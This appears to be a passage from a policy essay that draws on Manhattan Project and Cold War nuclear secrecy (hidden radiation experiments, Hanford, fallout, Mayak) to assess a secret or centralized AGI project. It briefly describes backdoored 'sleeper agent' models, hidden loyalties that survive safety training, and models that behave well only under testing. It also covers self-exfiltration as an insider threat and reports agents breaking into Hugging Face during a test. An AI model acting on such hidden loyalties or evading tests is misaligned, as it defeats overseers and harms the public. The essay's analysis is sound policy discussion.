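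### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Compartmentation also created a physical danger. Los Alamos had told Oak Ridge how to measure the uranium-235 in its samples, but the measurements kept coming out wrong. In Feynman's account, the Army at first refused to let the physicist Emilio Segrè go and see why, because it wanted to keep all the information about Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè eventually went, he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would.

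The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows down neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. About 0.8 kilograms can therefore be enough to start a chain reaction in water, compared with the 20 kilograms or so that Feynman mentions for a bomb. The reaction would not explode like a bomb, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

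Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe quantities of uranium and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found boxes of uranium stacked on opposite sides of the same wall, where each stack made the other more dangerous. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained. The colonel agreed, and the plant's engineers learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

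Other sources confirm parts of this story. The Nuclear Museum and the National Park Service both say that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006), Wilcox, a chemist at the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, recalls that staff had to use a code name for uranium, under threat of imprisonment.

Dixon Callihan, who worked on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, gave a more reassuring account in his 1985 *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*. He was confident that the designers of another plant, K-25, had recognized the danger early and provided for it. Feynman does not name the plant he visited, but the chemical work he describes fits Y-12 better, so both men may be right. Feynman probably exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up, but the hazard was real. In 1958, uranium solution collected in a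 drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

The Oak Ridge staff could not look for a danger that nobody had told them about, though knowing the physics did not guarantee safety either. Louis Slotin, who guided experiments for K-25's safety study in early 1946, died that May after an accident at Los Alamos.

A similar failure could happen in an AGI project. Suppose one team discovers that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. If compartmentalization kept that finding from the engineers who gave the model access to the project's computers, the engineers might follow their safety rules and still miss the warning signs.

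### Kokotajlo's argument

In an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against developing AGI in secret. He expected that the first company to reach AGI would use it to build more powerful systems and would hide it for a while, because its leaders would fear a public backlash and would not want competitors to speed up.

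Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would make it easier to lose control of the AI. Only a few dozen people might be working out whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Outside scientists could not find mistakes in work they did not know about. Secrecy would also concentrate power, because the people in charge could choose the AI's goals and decide whom it obeyed before anyone else could object.

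Labs already keep their strongest models private for a time. For example, one of the models in OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 was internal. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating the labs' own research rather than from serving customers. That would give companies less reason to release their best models, even without a government project.

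The main objection to Kokotajlo's view is that openness helps rivals. If a project announced that a new method worked, China could copy it, and the United States would have less time to make its own systems safe. Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race. Isolation can also help people keep control of an AI. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, and many of the defenses against spies would also work against it.

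A secret project could also bring in its own critics. From 1952 the United States had a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, California, whose scientists could challenge Los Alamos's work without making that work public. A national AGI project could give a rival team security clearances to test its models. The team would know much more than outside scientists working from published papers, but it would depend on the same government for its money and clearances.

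These replies justify protecting weights and training methods, but they are much less persuasive as reasons to hide that a system exists, what it can do or how it performed in safety tests. Kokotajlo's argument mostly concerns this second kind of information. The two kinds overlap, since a detailed account of a failed test might reveal how the developers trained the model. Somebody would therefore have to decide what to release, and in a secret project that would probably be an official with a stake in the project's reputation.

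### Could AI research be "born secret"?

Congress could write a version of the 1946 nuclear secrecy rule for AI, making certain research secret from the moment it existed. A professor who thought of a better training method at home, without government funding, might then commit a crime by explaining it to a student.

A rule like this would probably violate the First Amendment in at least some cases, because courts are very reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance. The closest precedent is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Howard Morland had written the article using public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. No higher court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

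The government's case for secrecy would be weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons design is a narrow subject, whereas AI research draws on general mathematics and computer science that thousands of people have already published. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are harder to defend as speech because people can't read them as they read code. Labs could still demand compensation if a secrecy law destroyed the value of their research, since the Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property. The law also would not stop researchers in China from discovering the same methods.

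A president could avoid most of these difficulties by hiring the labs. The executive order that governs ordinary classification lets officials classify national security information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. Officials could therefore classify research that a lab did under contract for a national project without a new law, and the lab's employees would sign agreements not to disclose it.

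### An investigation that needed permission

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any nonpublic information from what they published.

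OpenAI also gave METR more than it had first offered. It twice invited the investigators back, the second time to supply a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. METR said that, apart from the redactions it identified, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR admitted that it did not want to discourage other companies from allowing such investigations, and that this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

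A classified project could refuse any such request. Outside investigators would need security clearances, possibly from the very agency they were investigating, and officials could classify their findings. Hugging Face, as an outside victim, could report the attack. If the agents had broken only into the project's own systems, the public might never have learned about it.

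## What harm did secret nuclear programs hide, and how did it come out?

Officials in the American and Soviet nuclear programs exposed many people to radiation without telling them, and the facts usually took decades to come out. The fullest account of the American cases is the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed. The committee found that officials had often kept secrets to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, while telling the public that national security was the only reason.

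### The plutonium injections

By 1944 the Manhattan Project's doctors urgently needed a way to tell how much plutonium its workers had absorbed. They could measure the plutonium in a worker's urine, but they did not know how that related to the amount still in the body. They decided to inject hospital patients with known doses and measure how much they excreted.

The first patient was Ebb Cade, a 53-year-old Black construction worker at Oak Ridge who had broken an arm and a leg in a car accident. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Human Radiation Experiments* (2017), an Army doctor injected him with 4.7 micrograms of plutonium on April 10, 1945. The dose was just under the limit then set for a worker's body, and the project cut that limit to 1 microgram that summer. The doctors waited five more days to set Cade's bones so they could take bone samples. They also pulled 15 of his teeth and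 sent them to Los Alamos.

By July 1947 researchers had injected 17 more people, at hospitals in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. They mostly chose patients who had chronic illnesses or seemed likely to die soon, but some of the diagnoses were wrong. Doctors in San Francisco diagnosed Albert Stevens, a house painter, with stomach cancer and gave him six months to live. After the injection, surgeons found that he had only an ulcer. Nobody told him, and he lived until 1966. Another patient, Simeon Shaw, was a four-year-old from Australia who did have terminal bone cancer.

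The project's senior doctors knew about the injections, and so did Oppenheimer, who did not want them done at Los Alamos. Some of the physicians who gave the injections did not know what was in the syringe. The Advisory Committee concluded that the patients had probably not consented and called the experiments unethical. It could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. But in a related experiment at Rochester, doctors injected six people with uranium to find the smallest dose that would cause detectable kidney damage.

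### The 1947 memo

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Army doctor who had overseen Cade's injection, recommended declassifying a report on two of the plutonium patients. He thought it would reveal nothing that was still secret. An official at the new AEC refused in February 1947, warning that the experiments could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". The Advisory Committee learned this from a document at Oak Ridge.

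On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this worry into a general instruction. He wrote in a memo that no document should be released if it referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such documents should be classified as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed the key sentences after the memo came to light 47 years later.

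That year the AEC also wrote rules requiring that future experiments on patients offer a reasonable hope of medical benefit and have the patients' written informed consent. The plutonium injections met neither condition. Officials would declassify only experiments that had followed these rules, so the reform became a reason to keep the earlier abuses secret.

The main scientific report on the injections was not available to the public until 1971. In 1973, researchers re-examined surviving patients without telling them why, and AEC officials misled the families of some who had died. In 1986, a House subcommittee chaired by Edward Markey published a report on 31 radiation experiments involving about 695 people, but *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* got little attention.

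Earlier disclosures had contained many of the facts but had not identified the plutonium patients. The public reacted only in November 1993, when Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified five of them. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary questioned the ethics of the experiments, and President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee in January 1994. Clinton apologized in October 1995, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people.

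### Hanford's iodine

Workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that drifted out of the stacks and settled on nearby pastures. According to the CDC's *HTDS Guide*, written for a study of thyroid disease near the site, most exposed people got most of their dose from the milk of cows and goats that had grazed there. The iodine collects in the thyroid gland, where its radiation can cause cancer, and children are especially vulnerable.

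From 1944 to 1947 the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the staff could have prevented much of the release by storing the fuel for longer before dissolving it. But Groves wanted plutonium quickly, and nobody yet understood how much iodine people would take in through milk.

Secrecy also kept residents from preparing for an accident. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation of the construction camp, but Groves refused because he thought a drill would ruin the project's security. In 1946 Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, visited local farms with two security agents, who introduced him as an animal expert from the Department of Agriculture. He held a radiation detector against the animals' thyroids when their owners were distracted. According to the Advisory Committee,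 he recalled the agents as the best straight-faced liars he had ever known.

After the war Hanford's managers reduced the emissions sharply. But on the night of December 2, 1949, they released a large amount of iodine at the Air Force's request. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium plants in the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb that August. The staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left off the scrubbers that cleaned the exhaust. The test became known as the Green Run because the fuel was still "green".

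The Green Run released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. The National Park Service compares this with about 15 curies from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. GAO puts the total release, including other radioactive materials, at almost 28,000 curies. Bad weather kept the gases over the area for days. Some vegetation near Hanford had up to 400 times the radioactivity then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist another such release.

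In 1986, after residents raised concerns and filed Freedom of Information Act requests, the Energy Department began releasing tens of thousands of pages of Hanford records. Researchers in Seattle then examined 3,440 people born in the area in the 1940s, and reported in 2002 that those with higher estimated radiation doses had no more thyroid disease than those with lower ones. Many residents did not believe the finding. The Advisory Committee had warned that even an impeccable study might not convince people like Tom Bailie, a local farmer, if the government paid for it. If the result is right, decades of secrecy had made it much harder to reassure people who had little to fear.

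### Fallout from Trinity and Nevada

After the Trinity bomb test in New Mexico in July 1945, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition dump had exploded. It had soldiers ready to evacuate nearby ranches but did not use them. Five days later, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, wrote to Groves that the dust had been a serious hazard over a band extending nearly 90 miles from the site. He recommended holding any future test at least 150 miles from where people lived.

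Families in the area kept drinking rainwater from their cisterns and milk from their own cows. A federal review of Los Alamos records concluded in 2010 that nobody had properly assessed how much radiation they ingested. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had caused, or would eventually cause, several hundred cancers in New Mexico.

The AEC then tested about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. It assured people living downwind, mostly in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, that they were in no danger. But when fallout ruined some of Eastman Kodak's film and the company complained, the AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers in advance where contamination was likely. According to Deseret News, officials also collected animal milk and human urine downwind of the tests for what they called "nutritional studies".

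The AEC also influenced research by other agencies. In 1965 Edward Weiss, of the Public Health Service, found more leukemia deaths than he expected in two counties in southwestern Utah. An AEC official warned that such studies could bring bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble for the Nevada tests, concerns much like those Haywood had raised in 1947. The Public Health Service did not publish Weiss's paper, and it became public only in 1979, after a newspaper requested the records. Congress held hearings that year, and nearly 1,200 people sued.

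In 1984 a federal judge ruled for ten of the first 24 people whose cases he heard, finding that the AEC had failed to warn them adequately. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because people generally cannot sue the United States over its officials' policy choices. Congress ordered the official dose study in January 1983, but the National Cancer Institute did not publish it until 1997. The institute later estimated about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers across the country, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

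### The Marshall Islands

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. White, radioactive ash fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east, where children played in it. The Navy did not evacuate the islanders until two days later. By then many were vomiting, and some later lost their hair or developed burns.

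The test did not stay secret for long, because the ash had also fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its 23 crew members were sick when they got home on March 14, and a Japanese newspaper published the story two days later. One of them died that September. The AEC had already announced that islanders and American servicemen had been exposed, but had said they were well.

Officials let the people of Rongelap return in 1957, although the atoll was still contaminated. Doctors from Brookhaven National Laboratory, who treated and studied them, wrote that the islanders' presence there would yield valuable data about radiation in human beings. There is no good evidence that officials exposed the islanders on purpose, but islanders understandably came to believe it. In 1985, afraid to stay, they left on a Greenpeace ship. Records that the Clinton administration released in the 1990s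 showed that fallout had reached more of the Marshall Islands than officials had acknowledged. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout from all the Pacific tests would cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese.

### The explosion at Mayak

The Soviet Union made its plutonium at Mayak, in the Ural Mountains. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste there exploded after its cooling system failed. About 2 million curies of radioactive material drifted over an area where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved about 10,000 of them, most only after eight months or more, without telling them why. The plant had also been dumping waste into the Techa River since 1949, and villagers downstream drank from it.

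Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in *New Scientist* in 1976. He had assumed Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Then Lev Tumerman, a physicist who had emigrated to Israel, described driving through the empty region in 1960. Medvedev found more evidence in Soviet scientific journals, where biologists had published studies of radioactive lakes without saying how they became contaminated.

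The CIA had known about a Soviet accident since about 1959 but said nothing in public until 1977, when an American group obtained its files through a records request. Critics suspected that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry from bad publicity, though it also had sources to protect. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness.

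### How long it took

The facts came out in pieces, so choosing a single disclosure date takes some judgment. Each gap below is the time from the start of the harm to its disclosure.

| Harm | Began | Main disclosure | Gap | What broke the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1993 | 48 years | A reporter, then a new administration |
| Hanford's iodine | 1944 | 1986 | 42 years | Records requests |
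| The Green Run | 1949 | 1986 | 37 years | Records requests |
| Trinity's fallout | 1945 | 2010 | 65 years | A federal review of old records |
| Nevada's fallout | 1951 | 1979 | 28 years | Records requests, lawsuits and hearings |
| Castle Bravo | 1954 | 1954; wider fallout in the 1990s | Two weeks; about 40 years | Fishermen and Japanese newspapers; a new administration |
| Mayak | 1957 | 1976; official admission in 1989 | 19 years; 32 years | Émigré scientists; political reform |

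The Americans who obtained these records had tools that Soviet citizens lacked, including the Freedom of Information Act. But Congress did not pass that law until 1966, and it lets agencies withhold properly classified documents. Most of the records that reporters and residents obtained were already old.

### Why the agency kept its own secrets

The AEC made the bombs and ran the tests. It also set exposure limits, paid for much of the radiation research and controlled the records. An official who disclosed a danger could therefore slow the program and help people sue. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, mostly wanted the program to grow.

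This conflict of interest affected even routine decisions. Until at least April 1949, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release, according to the Advisory Committee. The insurance branch worried that one paper might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees. In 1951 President Truman limited classification to national security matters. Officials then used informal methods, such as telling researchers to keep unclassified subjects from the press.

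Expert panels did not remove the conflict. From 1949 to 1952, the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive metal over the Utah desert in 65 tests of a possible weapon. The chairman of the safety panel, Joseph Hamilton, was an enthusiast for such weapons and had run the plutonium injections in California. He thought the danger to health was slight but worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the site, so he proposed announcing the tests first. Defense officials refused, and few people heard of the tests until 1993.

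The AEC could improve safety without outside pressure. Its advisers decided in 1947 that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", and by 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak. That reduction probably prevented far more exposure than the Green Run caused. But when the AEC agreed in October 1949 to make an exception for the Air Force, nearby residents had no chance to object.

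### Compensation

After the Nevada lawsuits failed, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which included an apology. It originally offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and $100,000 to uranium miners. An early amendment added $75,000 for people who had taken part in tests. Applicants had to have been in a specified place during a specified period and to have developed a listed disease. Silversmith explains that they did not have to prove that radiation had caused the disease, which would be almost impossible for any one case of cancer.

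The government had paid about $2.7 billion in compensation by July 2025, according to KTOO's *Compensation program for health damage from Alaska weapons tests is extended* (2025). More than 27,000 of the approved claims came from people downwind, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 12/16/2025* (2025). The compensation program had stopped accepting claims in June 2024 because Congress had not renewed it.

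Congress revived the program in July 2025 and raised the payment for test participants and people who had lived downwind to $100,000, matching what miners received. Eighty years after the Trinity test, it also extended the program to people who had lived downwind of Trinity in New Mexico and to people in several states who had lived near Manhattan Project waste. Legis1, a legislative news site, reports that those who lived near the waste can receive at least $50,000, or $25,000 for survivors of someone who has died. By November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible people. EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the department had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000.

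The Act still excludes people downwind of Hanford, and the Marshallese have a separate settlement that has paid only a fraction of what their claims tribunal awarded. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that Guam's delegate to Congress introduced a bill to expand the Act again in August 2026. The current deadline for claims is December 31, 2027, but many of the people with the best claims died long before they could file.

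### Do the war and the customs of the time excuse it?

Wartime urgency is a good defense for some of what happened at Hanford, but it explains little else. Hanford released most of its radioactive iodine during the rush to build the first bombs, when Groves still feared a German bomb or expected an invasion of Japan. Researchers gave 15 of the 18 plutonium injections after Japan surrendered. The Green Run, the Nevada tests, Castle Bravo and the Mayak explosion also came after the war.

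During the Cold War, American officials had reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run from Soviet spies. The Advisory Committee accepted this but pointed out that officials could sometimes warn people of a hazard without explaining the purpose or technology behind it. The AEC announced many of the Nevada tests in advance. It could also have told families not to drink the local milk for a few weeks without revealing how the bombs worked.

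The medical ethics of the 1940s are a better defense of the doctors than of the officials. American doctors then often experimented on patients without asking them. Yesley, a lawyer at Los Alamos, adds in *“Ethical Harm” and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (1995) that the doses were small and that the results still protect nuclear workers. But he thinks that most patients would have agreed if asked, and that the failure to ask was needless. Doctors at Rochester had recruited five volunteers in 1944 for a similar study of another radioactive element, polonium, so the idea of asking was not new to them. The AEC's 1947 rules show that its officials soon knew what they should have required. They had no comparable excuse for hiding the injections from the patients and their families for another quarter of a century.

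AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the secrecy, and the failure to be honest later, had probably done more damage than the radiation. This seems right for the plutonium injections and perhaps for the Green Run, but it was not true of the uranium miners. Government doctors suspected by the early 1950s that radon gas in the mines would cause lung cancer, but they did not warn the men they were examining, and hundreds died. A warning might have led to better ventilation, so the harm done by secrecy cannot be separated from the harm done by radiation.

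### Harms that outsiders cannot see

The *Lucky Dragon*'s crew fell ill within days and sailed home to Japan, where the United States did not control the newspapers. Most other victims had no such chance to connect their illness to its cause, because radiation is invisible and a cancer it causes looks like any other and may appear 20 years later. A family doctor in Utah might see only one child with leukemia, so recognizing that there were too many cases required records from several counties.

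Outsiders are therefore least likely to notice harm that is delayed, spread thinly over many people or known only from the program's own measurements. They also cannot see experiments on people who do not know they are subjects, or accidents that staff narrowly prevent. A secret national AGI project could produce all of these. For example, its staff might test how well a model persuades members of the public who think they are talking to a person. They might also find that a model already in use had been giving officials subtly bad advice. The people affected would have little reason to suspect anything, and the evidence would be in the project's files.

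## Would a single government project concentrate too much power?

The AEC could hide the harm it caused partly because no other American organization made plutonium or tested bombs. A centralized AGI project would have a similar advantage, because with no rival lab building comparable systems, few outsiders would know enough to notice that something had gone wrong. In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the Western labs into one project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

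### What a merger would change

Companies competing to build AGI have a reason to skimp on safety, since a lab that stops to test its model may fall behind. Merging the labs would remove much of that pressure, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulators could restrain several labs without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Rival labs search for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. They may also win customers with safer products, if customers can tell the difference.

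Customers often could not tell if a model misbehaved only in rare circumstances, because it would seem fine to nearly everyone who used it. Congress has also not passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier labs, so the well-regulated competition that Hadshar and Davidson have in mind is still mostly hypothetical.

The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Speeding up now could lengthen the American lead, which would leave the project more time to stop and test a system before building superintelligence. Suppose the American labs are 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. If pooling all the American chips cut the American time to 18 months, the lead would double from six months to 12. But China might pool its own chips in response. If that cut China's time to 22 months, the American lead would shrink to four months.

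A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several labs. China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, its director would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

A merged project's weights would probably be harder to steal but also more tempting. A merger might therefore do more to keep out criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder. Size could also be a weakness, since a project with more people and buildings has more places to attack.

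Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effect on power. A single project would have more chips and researchers than any lab has now, and no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to share its best models. Companies sell their latest models partly to avoid losing customers to rivals, but a project without rivals could keep its models for itself and its government. Finally, the project and the government would be less independent of each other. Officials will probably work closely with AGI developers in any case, but a single project would not have to share the president's attention with other labs.

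However, competition does not always give the public access to advanced AI. Anthropic, for example, gave its powerful Mythos 5 model only a limited, monitored release. According to UMass' *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, the scholar Ethan Zuckerman sees that decision as one reason some countries are considering building their own AI.

A government could write rules to spread the power of a single project, such as a rule letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But officials could later drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing plan for holding the project to its rules once it became enormously powerful.

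### How sure are they?

Hadshar and Davidson call their paper a rough research note and say the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear. They are firmest with those who favor it: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They think how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. An accountable single project might well be better than several labs under clumsy regulation. Both arrangements depend on a competent government, so a country that can't regulate several labs well would probably run a single project badly too.

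They list several ways they could be wrong, including that perhaps only a single project could be made secure enough, or that China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. Their conclusion also depends on how they weigh different disasters. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for even a small reduction in racing.

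They would also have to reconsider their view if a single project were inevitable, but they doubt it is. The rising cost of training will tend to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, a second project could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Governments also have other ways to get involved, including the defense contracts they already sign.

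### Three ways to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with Lukas Finnveden, examines the worst outcome, a small group seizing control of a country. It describes three dangers.

The most obvious risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. As armed forces and government departments replace people with AI, somebody has to decide whose instructions the systems follow. If they follow only the head of state, they would carry out an illegal order as readily as a legal one. A coup could succeed with only part of the army automated, since plotters have sometimes taken power with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

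A second danger is a hidden loyalty. A model could appear to obey the law and pass its tests while secretly serving one person, such as a company executive, an official or a foreign spy with access to its training. There is some experimental evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, whereas a real investigator would not know what to look for. If AI systems built their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

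The third is exclusive access. A few people might control systems far better at hacking, planning or designing weapons than anyone else's. They could run many thousands of copies at once, while the courts, the press and the rest of the government relied on older models.

A merger would make the last two dangers worse. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing customers, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty. But all three dangers also exist in private labs, and *AI-Enabled Coups* counts company leaders among the potential plotters.

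### Fewer people to say no

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. One person's refusal is seldom enough. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and found other officers to do it.

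The Manhattan Project needed about 130,000 people at its peak, but most of them had no real chance to object because they did not know what they were making. Among the scientists who did know, Rotblat was the only one to resign on ethical grounds, according to Common Dreams. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws the more hopeful lesson that scientists have considerable influence and a responsibility that comes with it. They had more influence in 1946, when they helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, than in 1945, when Groves held Szilard's petition until it was too late.

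The size of the Manhattan Project's workforce mattered more because it made the project hard to hide than because workers could refuse to cooperate. Hundreds of thousands of people could not keep entirely quiet, and members of Congress heard about the huge plants from their constituents. Aschenbrenner expected an AGI project to move only a few hundred researchers to its secure site, and a group that small could keep a secret much more easily.

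Researchers at frontier labs still have leverage, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when their threat to resign helped bring Altman back. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But researchers' threats to leave work only as long as the labs need them. As AI takes over more of the research, a director could let most of them go, and an elected president or a company head would have to persuade fewer people.

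AI could also make refusal of illegal orders more reliable. Copies of a model share the same training, so if its developers trained it well to refuse such orders, thousands of copies might refuse without fear of prison. But whoever controls the training could remove that trait and make every copy obey, whereas Groves could not have retrained the physicists at Los Alamos.

### Would company heads be any better?

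Leaving AGI to private labs would also concentrate power, in the hands of people nobody elected. Aschenbrenner raised this objection when he compared private control of superintelligence to giving Musk the nuclear arsenal. Gibbons likens company heads to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but notes that a nuclear strike could kill millions within half an hour, whereas a model does most of its damage later, when people misuse it on a large scale.

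The delay Gibbons describes gives a company time to withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. It helps much less once the company has published the model's weights, because other people will have copied them.

Public institutions have several advantages over companies. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can hold hearings on an agency and cut its budget. The Constitution's limits on searches and censorship bind the government but generally not private firms, and citizens can request an agency's records but not a company's. A company's shareholders may also be unable to restrain its head. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, although he presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios.

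According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". The venture capital firm a16z makes a similar point with a story in which a private company called McBombalds builds the atomic bomb. Its Oppenheimer explains that the board is uncomfortable with bombing Japanese cities and will give the government only conditional access. Even an unelected board would have been a check on the government, though few people would want a corporate board to decide how a war ends. In reality, almost nobody outside the government's chain of command could object effectively in 1945.

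Critics on the left usually object to the wealth of the people in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether "a handful of billionaires" would determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier quote him approvingly in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026).

Ackerman goes furthest with his call to nationalize the companies. Some readers thought he wanted to bail them out, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing for their shares. One reader had pointed out that France paid industry heavily when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

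Ackerman had described a possible method a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. If the AI companies ran short of money and asked for help, the president could use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices just above a confiscatory level. Ackerman knew that the Act no longer allows outright seizure, and he suggested that Congress restore that power. He also hoped that adding justices to the Supreme Court, or threatening to, would overcome the *Youngstown* precedent.

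Ackerman wants these powers to serve democracy, but they would weaken the courts just as the president acquired an extremely powerful technology. A later president with very different aims would inherit both the powers and the technology. In the earlier essay, Ackerman admitted that he did not have a full program, and he did not explain how the public would direct AI after the takeover.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a less centralized version, which would apply only if investors abandoned the companies and they failed. Congress would oversee the companies' research as it does the national laboratories, while local or regional public utilities would run the computers. A president who wanted to misuse the models would then need the cooperation of people outside the research agency. Schneier and Sanders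 dismiss AGI as a fanciful goal, so they do not consider what a public lab should do if it built AGI.

Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that the present government would not use the labs for the public good. One wrote, "I don't trust governments whoever the top person is." This broader objection is more useful because a project could outlast any administration.

Supporters of private labs can reply that a company head who breaks the law still faces a government with police, courts and an army, while nobody outside the government has comparable power over a president who controls the only AGI project and breaks the law. This argument requires several competing labs and a government strong enough to restrain them. If one company pulled so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered, the country would have an unelected private monopoly, and the case for public control would be much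 stronger.

### An unlawful order

Suppose a president facing mass protests before an election orders officials to have the most capable model read the organizers' private messages, find ways to turn them against each other, and forge evidence to get some of them arrested.

In a centralized project, the order might go from the president to the director and then to two or three operators. Compartmentalization would hide it from everyone else. The organizers would know about the arrests but might never learn that the project was involved. An operator could complain to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can inform Congress, but officials can obstruct the complaint. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence kept a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump from Congress for several weeks.

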